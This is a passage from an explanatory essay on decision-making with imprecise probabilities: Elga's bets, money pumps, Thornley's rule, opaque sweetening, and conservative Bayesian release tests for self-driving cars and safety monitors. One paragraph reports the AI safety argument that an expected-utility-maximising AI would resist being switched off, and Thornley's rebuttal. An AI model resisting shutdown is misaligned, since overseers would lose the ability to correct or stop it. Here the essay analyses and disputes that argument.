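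A more radical response is to leave out the consequences that nobody can assess. In Mogensen's example, bed nets save about one more child's life than the alternative gift, but could raise or lower the risk of extinction. If the donor sets aside the change in risk, the nets are better by about one life. Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and others have developed this idea under the name *bracketing*. It is appealing because the saved life gives the donor a reason to choose the nets, and the effect on extinction risk gives no reason to prefer either gift.

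The result can depend on which consequences the person leaves out. Suppose that a project affects three villages, and that x could be anything from −2 to 2:

| Village | Effect of the project |
|---|---|
| A | x |
| B | 1 − x |
| C | −1 − x |

The total is −x, which could be positive or negative. If we leave out village C, the effects on A and B add up to 1 and the project should go ahead, but if we leave out village B instead, the effects on A and C add up to −1 and it should not. Both options leave out only one village, and the figures give no reason to prefer either. Dividing the effects by person or by date, instead of by village, could produce another answer.

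Bracketing also ignores what may be an action's largest consequences. A donor who thinks that all consequences count equally may find this hard to accept, because being hard to predict does not make human extinction less bad. Another option is to consider all the consequences, accept that they do not settle the choice, and decide on other grounds, such as a promise or a duty to relieve present suffering. This avoids having to choose which consequences to leave out, but it only helps people who recognise such duties.

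### What each method adds

The methods differ in what they add to the credal set, and this often determines what they choose:

| Method | What it adds | Choice on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | a default | the option already held, unless it is 4 or 6 |
| Cautious completion | an attitude to ambiguity | option 5 |
| Levi's two tests | the same attitude, applied only to E-admissible options | option 3 |
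| Nested sets | a confidence level for each level of stakes | option 3, or none if the stakes are high |
| Extent of support | a measure on the set | option 3 |

Option 3's success depends heavily on the payoffs in this example. In the warehouse example, Levi's rule selects method B for its greater security, while the extent of support favors method A, which is better over almost 99% of the possible probabilities of flooding. A firm that hadn't decided between the two rules still wouldn't know where to store its goods.

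The additions also differ in how easily other people can check them. An organisation can publish its default, and the confidence it requires for each level of stakes, before it knows which option they will favour. A measure on the set is harder to publish in advance, because a suitable scale may not be apparent until someone has described the problem in detail, and by then it may be clear which option each scale favours.

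## Sequences of choices and the charge of irrationality

A person can make a permissible choice at every step and still end up with less than they could have had for certain. Some philosophers conclude that the usual rules for credal sets are faulty. Others conclude that having a credal set or an incomplete preference is itself irrational.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known example comes from Elga. Someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one straight after the other. If p is the probability of heads, the possible results in dollars are:

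| Bets taken | Heads | Tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You know in advance that you will get both offers and that you will learn nothing between them. You care only about money and value every dollar equally.

With a single probability, you would never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, and every p meets at least one of these conditions. But if p could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15. Maximality and E-admissibility then allow you to refuse bet A, because you would expect to lose on it if p were high, and then to refuse bet B, because you would expect to lose on it if p were low. You end up with nothing, when accepting both bets would have given you 5 for certain. If you had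 chosen among all four combinations at once, both rules would have ruled out refusing both bets.

Elga infers that there is no acceptable way to act on a credal set, so a perfectly rational person must have a single probability for everything. The argument depends on rejecting several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to act on the midpoint of the range. With a range from 10% to 80%, you would then value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too weak to fix a probability, it should also be too weak to fix a price. Another is to let your choices change your beliefs, so that refusing bet A narrows your range to the values that justified refusing it. The objection is that putting on a rain poncho should then make you confident that it will rain.

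The most natural repair is to require the second choice to fit the first, so that anyone who refuses bet A must take bet B. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether she has just refused bet A or never heard of it. Since nothing she cares about differs between the two cases, it seems that she cannot be rationally required to take bet B in one but free to refuse it in the other. She may have planned to take it, but Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

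### Looking ahead

Elga originally thought that Γ-maximin also allowed people to refuse both bets. It does if they consider each bet alone, because each has a lower expectation of −10. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule for a person who looks ahead. That person starts from the second bet and works backwards:

1. If I have taken bet A, taking bet B gives me 5 for certain, and refusing it leaves me with a lower expectation of −10. I will take it.
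2. If I have refused bet A, taking bet B gives me a lower expectation of −10, and refusing it gives me 0. I will refuse it.
3. My first choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so I should take bet A.

Elga (2012) conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. This solution also respects the principle about Sally. Someone who has refused bet A treats bet B as if it were the only offer. Only someone who has taken bet A treats bet B differently, because for that person it is a hedge and the possible totals are different.

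Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an agent who uses Γ-maximin with foresight never refuses both bets, whatever the range of p. If the lowest p is above 0.4, an agent who refuses bet A will take bet B. If the lowest p is 0.4 or less, the lower expectation of refusing bet A is at most 0 and that of taking it is at least 5, so the agent takes bet A. Chandler leaves open whether the result holds for Γ-maximax, but a similar check suggests that it does. An agent who uses this rule and refuses bet A will take bet B if the highest p is above 0.4. If the highest p is 0.4 or less, the agent will take bet A.

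Foresight does not help with maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance, because these rules leave the second choice open. A person deciding about bet A therefore cannot work out what they will do about bet B. Suppose they expect to decide about bet B at random. Under the distribution in the set that makes heads certain, refusing bet A is worth 7.5 on average and taking it is worth −2.5. Since refusing is best under that distribution, all three rules allow it.

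*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) turns this into an objection to every solution that relies on foresight. Someone with no definite probability for rain in London on a distant date might pay 45 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if it rains, but could just as easily have refused. Mahtani argues that such instability is typical of imprecise beliefs. People who choose on a whim cannot predict their own choices, so they cannot reason backwards from them. This describes most people fairly well, but it applies less well to an organisation that has adopted Γ-maximin as a written policy, because the organisation can predict its response to bet B by reading the policy.

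A different reply is to accept that a person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard rules that merely permit refusing both as legitimate. In support, Chandler points out that the person in the example never chooses between accepting both bets and refusing both, because accepting both is no longer possible after refusing bet A. This would be a good excuse for refusing both if bet B came as a surprise, but the person knew about it from the start and could see that accepting both would yield 5.

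### Borrowing consistency from a single distribution

Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have each proposed a rule that forbids refusing both bets but is less cautious than Γ-maximin. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) compares them. On Moss's account, a person identifies with one distribution in the set and rarely switches to another between closely spaced choices. On Rinard's, a combination of choices is definitely impermissible if it is impermissible under every distribution. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) proposes avoiding any first step that could lead to a sequence that is not best under any distribution. Refusing both bets violates all three rules because some other combination is better under every p.

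Bradley's objection is that these rules also condemn the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose that someone chooses between bets I and II on a first draw, and then between bets III and IV on a second draw from the same urn, before seeing either ball. Each bet pays 1 unit if it wins, and λ is the probability of blue. The expected totals are:

| Bets chosen | Expected total |
|---|---|
| I, then IV | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
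| I, then III | 1/3 + (1 − λ) = 4/3 − λ |
| II, then IV | λ + 2/3 |
| II, then III | λ + (1 − λ) = 1 |

The usual choices, I and IV, are best only if λ is exactly 1/3, when all four totals are equal. If the prize for bet II is slightly bigger, they are not best for any λ. The three rules therefore cannot justify a firm preference for I and IV, and that preference is one of the main reasons people give for using credal sets.

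Bradley also says that Γ-maximin requires I and IV, with or without foresight. This seems right only for someone who values each bet separately. For someone who adds the bets together, as in the reply to Elga, II followed by III is also worth exactly 1 whatever λ is, so Γ-maximin with foresight permits I and IV but does not require them. The objection to the other three rules still holds, because Bradley asks only that a rule permit the Ellsberg choices.

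### The money pump

Elga's bets concern imprecise beliefs. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards, and the version for incomplete preferences works whether the gap comes from beliefs or from tastes. In Ellsberg's urn with the original prizes, the bet on blue is unranked against a bet on red worth 2, and also against one worth 2.1. Suppose that you hold the red bet worth 2.1, and someone offers you two trades in turn:

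1. Swap it for the bet on blue. You do not prefer the red bet, so you may accept.
2. Swap the bet on blue for the red bet worth 2. You do not prefer the blue bet, so you may accept.

You now have 2, and could have kept 2.1 by doing nothing.

Because your preferences are incomplete, they permit both trades but require neither, and you can refuse either one without giving up anything you prefer. The classic money pump instead exploits someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. That person's preferences require every trade, even at a small fee, so they keep paying to cycle through the same three options.

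Bewley's inertia blocks the money pump at the first step, because under at least one distribution the bet on blue is no better than the bet on red. But a person who applies inertia separately to each of Elga's bets refuses both and misses out on the 5, because neither bet alone is better than doing nothing under every distribution in the set. They get it only if they treat "take both" as a single plan.

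Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a rule that handles both problems: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. The rule forbids taking the red bet worth 2 after giving up the one worth 2.1. If you refuse bet A, you have turned down a certain 5, so the rule requires you to take bet B rather than end up with 0.

Thornley also shows that this rule never makes you act against your preferences if your strict preferences are transitive, you know all the offers in advance and you can reason backwards. Suppose you preferred x to y, but the rule made you take y because x was worse than some option w you had turned down. Then y would also be worse than w, by transitivity. Everything still available would be worse than w, and you would have foreseen this and taken w.

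The essay responds to a common argument in AI safety that a sufficiently advanced AI system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it, and that such a system is likely to resist being switched off. Supporters often cite "coherence theorems" for the first step, but Thornley replies that these theorems do not establish it. Savage's theorem, for example, assumes completeness and does not address exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse than an alternative, but it also assumes completeness. An AI system with incomplete preferences could avoid the pump by following Thornley's rule. Whether developers could train a system to do so is a separate question.

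### The price of remembering

Thornley's rule makes the right choice depend on the past. Two people can hold the same bet on blue, have the same beliefs and values, and receive the same offer, yet one must refuse it and the other may accept. Elga found this difference unjustifiable in Sally's case.

Philosophers who defend *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think that a rational person sometimes has to follow a plan even when it no longer serves their current desires. They argue that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards. Critics such as Michael Bratman compare this to worshipping a rule for its own sake. The criticism has less force here than in most cases of resolute choice, because you use the plan only to choose among options that your preferences leave open, so you never have to take something you like less.

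The rule also works less well when offers come as a surprise. Suppose you swap the red bet worth 2.1 for the blue one, and the organiser then unexpectedly cancels the blue bet and lets you choose between red bets worth 2 and 1.9. Taken literally, the rule forbids both. It needs an exception for events you could not foresee, and someone then has to judge what was foreseeable. In organisations, the staff who decide about the second offer may also not know what their predecessors turned down.

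Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to construct a money pump that works even on careful people. A careful person would refuse the first trade, because it can lead to a slightly worse version of what they already have and cannot lead to anything they prefer. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution, and designs a longer series of offers to exploit people who take it. If small changes in price also leave their preferences unchanged, an extended version can lead them to pay a large sum at the outset to make the exploiter go away.

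The argument depends on many premises. An important one is *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what you should choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Thornley's rule violates this principle. Gustafsson also considers the worry that precaution seems unnecessary for someone who is sure they will not make the later, harmful trade, as a person who follows Thornley's rule would be. The pump therefore shows that a person with incomplete preferences must either let the past influence their choices or risk an avoidable loss, but it does not by itself refute such preferences.

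### Plans that Γ-maximin abandons

Γ-maximin ranks every pair of options, so it is not vulnerable to the money pump. However, a person who follows it may make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Teddy Seidenfeld drew attention to this problem, and *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) adapts one of his examples.

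An event E has a probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. You may pay 0.35 units to see the result of a fair coin toss that is independent of E. You then choose between a bet that pays 1 if E happens, a bet that pays 1 if it does not, and 0.4 for certain.

The best plan under Γ-maximin is to bet on E if the coin lands heads and against E if it lands tails. Before the toss, this plan is worth

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

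whatever p is, which leaves 0.15 after the fee. But suppose that the coin lands heads. The other half of the hedge has gone, and the bet on E now has a lower expectation of only 0.25. Γ-maximin prefers the certain 0.4. It does the same after tails, so you end up with 0.05.

Under a second offer, you can commit in advance to the same pair of bets for 0.4 units, with no chance to change your mind.

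| Strategy | Lower expectation after the fee |
|---|---|
| See the coin, then carry out the plan | 0.15 |
| Commit to the plan in advance | 0.10 |
| See the coin, then take the certain 0.4 | 0.05 |

If you can foresee your own behaviour, you know you won't carry out the first strategy, so you choose the second. You pay an extra 0.05 for the same bets to prevent yourself from changing course later. For the same reason, Γ-maximin can lead people to pay to avoid free information.

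Problems like this one are usually drawn as a *decision tree*, which branches wherever the person makes a choice or a chance event occurs. One way to solve a tree is to list every complete strategy and compare their values at the start. Another is to begin with the last choices, delete whatever the person would not choose there, and work back. Both methods give the same expected utility when there is a single distribution, but with Γ-maximin the first gives 0.15 in this problem and the second gives 0.10. The first answer is useful only to someone who can keep to a plan, such as a regulator that sets binding conditions for every stage of a release before it begins.

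Listing every strategy soon becomes impractical because the number multiplies with each further choice, so Kikuti and colleagues work backwards. E-admissibility always rules out the certain 0.4 in this tree, because under any p one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5. The plan to hedge therefore remains permissible. Maximality permits the 0.4 after both heads and tails, since neither bet is better under every p in the set. But when the calculation reaches the start of the tree, maximality eliminates the strategy of taking the 0.4 after either result, because the hedge is better by 0.10 under every p.

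This creates an odd restriction for someone who follows maximality. After heads, they may take the 0.4 as long as they would have placed a bet after tails. Nobody else could check whether they had followed this restriction, because the coin lands only once.

### Opaque sweetening

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle that involves only one choice. Suppose you cannot rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, and an extra dollar with either would not change this. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize to put in the left box, puts the other in the right box, and adds a dollar to the right box. You have to pick a box without knowing which prize is in which.

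| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | egg | album |
| Right | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

If you reason state by state, there seems to be no need to pick the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, you do not prefer the album and a dollar to the egg. If it landed tails, you do not prefer the egg and a dollar to the album. So you can be certain that you would have no preference if you knew what was in the boxes.

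If you reason from the odds, the right box is clearly better. Each box gives you an even chance of the egg or the album, and the right box adds a dollar either way. In terms of the set U of utility functions, the advantage of the right box is

½ [u(egg and $1) − u(egg)] + ½ [u(album and $1) − u(album)],

which is positive for every u in U that values a dollar. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues therefore recommends the right box. To reject this, you have to give up independence, transitivity, or the idea that only the odds of each prize matter.

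Hare favored taking the dollar. Miriam Schoenfield disagreed in 2014, arguing that if you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, rationality cannot require you to choose one over the other. In the same year, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar principle, that you may choose an option if it is not worse than its rival in any state.

The committee picture favours Hare. After heads, the members who love the egg want the left box and those who love the album want the right one, and after tails their preferences are reversed. But before anyone looks, every member expects the right box to be worth a dollar more. The state-by-state argument treats two missing preferences as two ties. Two ties would add up to a tie, but when the boxes are unranked, the left can be better on some utility functions and the right on others, and these differences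 can cancel out across the two states. Someone who does not think of their values as a committee may still find Schoenfield's principle more convincing than any axiom about lotteries.

Harvey Lederman has developed a sharper version of the conflict. Under his principle of *negative dominance*, one lottery is better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second. The right box meets this condition, because the egg and a dollar is better than the egg. But Lederman proves that negative dominance conflicts with independence for incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes.

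Troffaes's coin shows how such conflicts arise. A lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 is better than option 5 under every distribution, although neither option 2 nor option 3 alone is better than option 5 under every distribution. The unanimity rule therefore violates negative dominance if we count the options as the lottery's outcomes. Christian Tarsney, Lederman and Dean Spears have since combined a weak form of negative dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, the two principles cannot both hold if some outcomes are incomparable in value, and they present this as an argument against incomparability.

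### How far the arguments reach

Elga's bets provide a good argument against applying maximality or E-admissibility to each offer separately when a person knows which offers will follow. Seidenfeld's example provides a good argument against Γ-maximin, at least for people who cannot commit themselves in advance. In both cases a person can change the rule and keep the credal set. Elga's stronger conclusion that beliefs must be precise requires the premise that past choices cannot affect what a person should do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Bradley and Steele, objects that the same argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets.

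Gustafsson accepts a conclusion of that kind, and anyone who accepts all his premises should too. But separability is harder to believe for incomplete preferences than for complete ones. You don't need to consider the past if your preferences rank the options in front of you. When they don't, remembering what you gave up is a sensible way to choose among the permissible options, and it takes little effort if you keep records.

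The negative dominance results are potentially more damaging because they do not involve a sequence of choices, so better memory cannot help. If rationality required negative dominance, they would show that incomplete preferences are irrational. This requirement is doubtful for credal sets, since hedging works by combining options that are each unranked against a safe alternative into a package that is better than that alternative.

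## Release tests for safety-critical systems

A regulator deciding whether a new system may go into use has much the same problem as someone betting on a coin of unknown bias. In the simplest model there are two options. Releasing the system brings a benefit b, and also a loss L if the system causes serious harm, which has probability p. Holding it back is worth 0. The expected value of release is therefore

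b − pL,

which is positive when p is below b/L. If the evidence gives only a range for p, the unanimity rule divides the cases into three zones:

| Range of p | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Upper end below b/L | release |
| Lower end above b/L | hold |
| b/L inside the range | none |

Suppose that b is 1 and L is 1,000, so the threshold is 0.1%, and that the evidence allows any p from 0.01% to 1%. Release is then worth between −9 and 0.9, and the rules disagree:

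| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | release is better below 0.1% and worse above it | no recommendation |
| Γ-maximin (worst case) | −9 against 0 | hold |
| Minimax regret | release could fall short by 9, holding by 0.9 | hold |
| Γ-maximax (best case) | 0.9 against 0 | release |
| Hurwicz, with weight w on the worst case | 0.9 − 9.9w against 0 | release only if w is below 1/11 |

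With two options, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. The midpoint here is about 0.5%, so the result is to hold. If the range ended at 0.15%, the midpoint would be 0.08% and the result would be to release, while under Γ-maximin it would still be to hold. On a logarithmic scale, however, the midpoint of the original range is 0.1%, which equals the threshold.

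### The cost of holding back

Valuing the second option at 0 assumes that nothing bad happens while the system is held back. That is often wrong, since an emergency braking system prevents no crashes until it is released. Suppose that holding has an expected loss between 0 and 20 units. Release is now the better option under Γ-maximin, because its worst case is −9, compared with −20 for holding. It is also better under minimax regret, because release could fall short of holding by at most 9, while holding could fall short of release by as much as 20.9. Hurwicz's rule gives the same result, whatever the weight. Maximality still gives no recommendation.

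Γ-maximin selects the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss, so it does not inherently favour delay. In this example, it switches to release once the expected loss from holding could exceed 9. If an agency studies the risks of release in detail but enters zero for the loss from delay because nobody has measured it, that zero may determine which option the rule selects.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

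The model takes the range for p as given. For a new system, the range has to come from tests and from what engineers knew before the tests. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the two without requiring a complete prior distribution. Reliability researchers first developed it for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems. It has five steps:

1. The assessor states only those prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets the design goal.
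2. Every prior distribution that fits these beliefs goes into the credal set.
3. The assessor chooses a claim to check, for example that the failure rate is no higher than a certain bound.
4. The assessor conditions each prior on the test results and finds the lowest probability that any of them then gives the claim.
5. The assessor accepts the claim only if this lowest probability reaches a level set in advance.

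The beliefs stated in step 1 can exclude the extreme priors that cause belief inertia, so the tests can make a difference.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, interpret the procedure as a special case of Γ-maximin with two options, "accept" and "reject". If the software's failure rate is X, accepting is worth (1 − X)^m, the probability that the software acts correctly on all of the next m occasions when it has to act. Rejecting is worth a fixed number, the lowest such probability the assessor would tolerate. The assessor accepts if the lower expectation of (1 − X)^m, given the test results, is at least that number.

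On this reading, the method releases a system only in the first of the three zones and holds it when there is no recommendation. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the fixed number would be 99.9%. Because rejecting has a fixed value, the test also leaves out the uncertain loss from delay that reversed Γ-maximin's choice above. A regulator who cares about that loss has to include it in the value of "reject".

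### Miles without a fatality

Self-driving cars are the best-known application. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask how far a car must drive without a fatality before an assessor can conclude that it is at least as safe as a human driver. They treat each mile as an independent trial with the same unknown fatality rate X. The assessor has prior confidence θ that X is no higher than a design goal ε, and wants to claim that X is no higher than a less demanding bound p.

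A car with fatality rate x drives n miles without a fatality with probability (1 − x)^n, which is higher for safer cars. The worst-case prior follows in two steps:

1. A share θ of the prior probability has to lie at or below ε, where it supports the claim. It gives the least support if it all lies at ε, because the most dangerous of these cars is the least likely to produce a clean record.
2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst case puts it all above p. It does the most damage just above p, because the safest of the cars that fail the claim is the likeliest to produce a clean record.

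The worst-case prior therefore has only two points, and the lowest confidence in the claim after n clean miles is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

To reach confidence c, the car needs approximately

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

miles without a fatality. Nobody has to believe this odd-looking prior. It only shows how little the stated beliefs and the record together guarantee.

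The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues take this as p, set the design goal 100 times lower, and require 95% confidence:

| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the design goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

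The classical figure comes from Kalra and Paddock's study at the RAND Corporation. Strigini (2021) translates it into 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Classical confidence means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a fatality, whereas the Bayesian figures give the probability that the car meets the bound, given the record.

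A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, so the test is easy to pass. Most of the assessor's 95% confidence comes from believing, before any road testing, that the car was probably 100 times safer than a human driver. By the same formula, an assessor who started with 50% confidence in that belief would need about 273 million miles without a fatality, and one who started with 95% would need no road testing.

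Someone therefore has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be based on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would ask how often similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Popov (2025) is less hopeful in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, citing evidence that the safety monitors in self-driving cars are far from perfect.

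The method is more practical for less demanding claims. Suppose a vehicle works on a closed industrial site, with a design goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the method requires about 830 failure-free miles, while the classical test requires about 3,000.

### Confidence in a bound and the expected rate

The release model at the start of this section needs the expected probability of harm, which is a different quantity from confidence in a bound. Each has its own worst-case prior. An earlier theorem that Zhao and colleagues quote gives the highest expected fatality rate after n clean miles. The share θ is again at ε, but the rest is at whichever rate q makes the expected rate highest:

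[εθ(1 − ε)^n + q(1 − q)^n (1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

With 90% prior confidence, the worst-case expected death rate falls to the human rate after about 3.6 million miles, whereas reaching 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human takes 69 million. After 3.6 million miles, the worst-case prior still gives a probability of about 4% that the car is 26 times as dangerous as a human driver. A regulator who cares only about the expected number of deaths could accept the car at that point, but one who especially wants to avoid putting a very dangerous car on the road would ask for more miles.

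The choice of claim therefore affects the mileage as much as the prior does. Zhao and colleagues also warn against using the worst-case prior for one claim to check another, because any error this causes makes the system look safer than the evidence guarantees.

### When no mileage is enough

If the claim is stricter than the design goal, clean driving can never support it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and the manufacturer wants to claim that it is 200 times safer. One prior in the set places all of that 90% exactly at the design goal. Under that prior the claim is false however long the clean record, so the lowest confidence in the claim is zero. The assessor would first need some evidence for the stricter rate from another source.

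Claims slightly weaker than the goal can be supported in principle, but they require a very large number of miles because the formula divides by p − ε, which is small when the claim is close to the goal. Supporting a claim that the car is 50 times safer than a human takes about 6.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence that it meets the goal of being 100 times safer.

### After a fatality

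One fatality changes the worst case. The favourable 90% now supports the claim least if it lies at the lowest physically possible fatality rate, because a car that safe would almost certainly not have had the fatality. Zhao and colleagues put this limit at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. With one fatality, supporting the claim that the car matches human drivers takes about 1.56 billion miles in total, compared with 69 million without one.

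The limit had little effect on the required mileage before the fatality, but it has a large effect now. If it were 10⁻¹² instead, the total would be about 920 million miles, and if it were zero, no mileage would be enough. An assessor would therefore need good evidence for a number that is very hard to measure.

The gap between the methods remains when more fatalities have been recorded. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 fatalities on record, the classical test needs about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, while the conservative method needs 79 billion.

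Salako and Muhammad find a similar pattern for software that acts only on demand. Suppose an assessor wants 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one failure. The conservative method uses only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, with boundaries at 0.0001% and 0.01%. Under this method, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 with one.

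A poor choice of boundaries can make the claim impossible to support after a failure. If the upper boundary were 0.1%, for example, the worst-case prior would leave the failure rate at 0.1% even after an endless run of successes. Software with that rate has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without failure, so nobody could claim 82%. This looks too harsh for software that has failed once in millions of attempts. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method can be only as conservative as the stated beliefs allow, so an assessor who finds the result absurd should look for evidence that supports more specific beliefs.

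### Clustered failures, new versions and missing details

All these figures assume that failures are independent, but failures may cluster, for instance in bad weather. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem for a monitor that can override a self-driving car's decisions. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, the lowest confidence in the monitor rises as correct decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. A monitor with a high overall failure rate could also produce a very long run without failures if it stayed in easy conditions.

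Developers also update their software and move into new cities. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and that the assessor has confidence φ that version B is no worse. To make the same claim for version B, the assessor needs

- no further miles if φ is 100%
- about 19 million if φ is 99%
- over 170 million if φ is 80%.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that version A needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that version A met the design goal, but knew only that version B was probably no worse than A. The calculation also applies to moving the same car from one city to another.

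A longer record for version A can increase the miles that version B needs. If φ is below 100%, some priors in the set give some probability to version A having the lowest possible fatality rate while version B's rate is just above the claimed bound. The better version A performs, the more probable this combination becomes.

Developers often point to a falling rate of disengagements, which occur when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning tests but unsafe as evidence for release. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may intervene less as they come to trust the car. A falling rate over past updates also does not show that the latest update was an improvement.

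Missing details in the failure record can change how much evidence an assessor needs. The monitor in the 2026 study can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one who knows only that a failure occurred. If there are no failures, both need the same number of correct decisions. After one failure, the better-informed assessor may need a thousand times as many further correct decisions as the other, or may never regain confidence.

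A record that omits the type of failure makes the monitor look safer than one that includes it. Suppose the failure was an unnecessary intervention. Under some priors in the set, a monitor that meets its goal never makes that mistake, so an assessor who knows the type would conclude that the monitor does not meet its goal. An assessor who does not know the type cannot conclude this. Assessors can solve this problem by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest result. Evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake also helps, because it rules out the most extreme priors.

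### Different roads

Total mileage does not show the conditions in which a car was driven. Popov proposes a model with several operating conditions, each with its own accident rate. Both the rates and the share of driving in each condition are uncertain. In an invented example with five conditions, the assessor initially expects 10% of driving to be in the most dangerous one. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, including 127 in that condition.

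The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the expected share of dangerous driving rises to about 23%. The expected overall accident rate therefore rises from about 0.23% to 0.245% per mile, even though nothing went wrong during the drive. Under the model, confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3% falls from 82% before the drive to 76% afterwards. Conservative Bayesian inference based on total miles gives 93% after the same drive.

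Part of this result depends on the debatable assumption that the test routes are evidence about where the cars will drive later. If the testers chose difficult roads on purpose, the expected shares should stay as they were, and the overall rate would fall to about 0.195%. The objection to counting total miles is still sound, because a clean record on quiet motorways is little evidence of safety on busy city streets.

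Salako and Muhammad respond that conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given model and set of evidence, and that it would have been conservative in Popov's example if the model had included the operating conditions. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an assessor still cannot rely on the word "conservative" without checking what the model leaves out. *CUBICS* (2026) takes the more detailed approach of estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation, but the test miles then have to cover every situation, including the rare ones.

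Popov also finds the conservative method too sensitive to accidents. If the fleet had two accidents in the 500 miles, the method would give about 0.003% confidence that the accident rate is at most 0.2%, compared with 34% under Popov's model. A regulator using the conservative method could reject a reasonably good car because of two early accidents.

### Releasing in stages

If a developer cannot collect enough evidence before release, some of it has to come from use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that the developer claim only that the fleet will probably have no accident over a limited future period, rather than that its long-run accident rate is very low. The *confidence horizon* is the amount of driving the fleet can do while the risk of an accident stays within an accepted level. A period without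 accidents extends the horizon and so allows more driving, a process they call *confidence bootstrapping*.

Salako and Muhammad describe a simple prior, from earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo, that shows how this can work. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's software has no fault that could cause an accident, and has no opinion about the accident rate q if there is such a fault. After k clean miles, the probability of an accident in the next m miles is

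0.1(1 − q)^k [1 − (1 − q)^m] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^k].

If q were very high, the car would probably have crashed already. If it were very low, the car would probably get through the next m miles as well. The worst case is somewhere in between, and for large k it depends only on the ratio of m to k:

| Next stage, compared with the miles already driven | Highest probability of an accident |
|---|---|
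| The same distance | 2.6% |
| Three times as far | 4.9% |
| Ten times as far | 7.3% |
| No limit | 10% |

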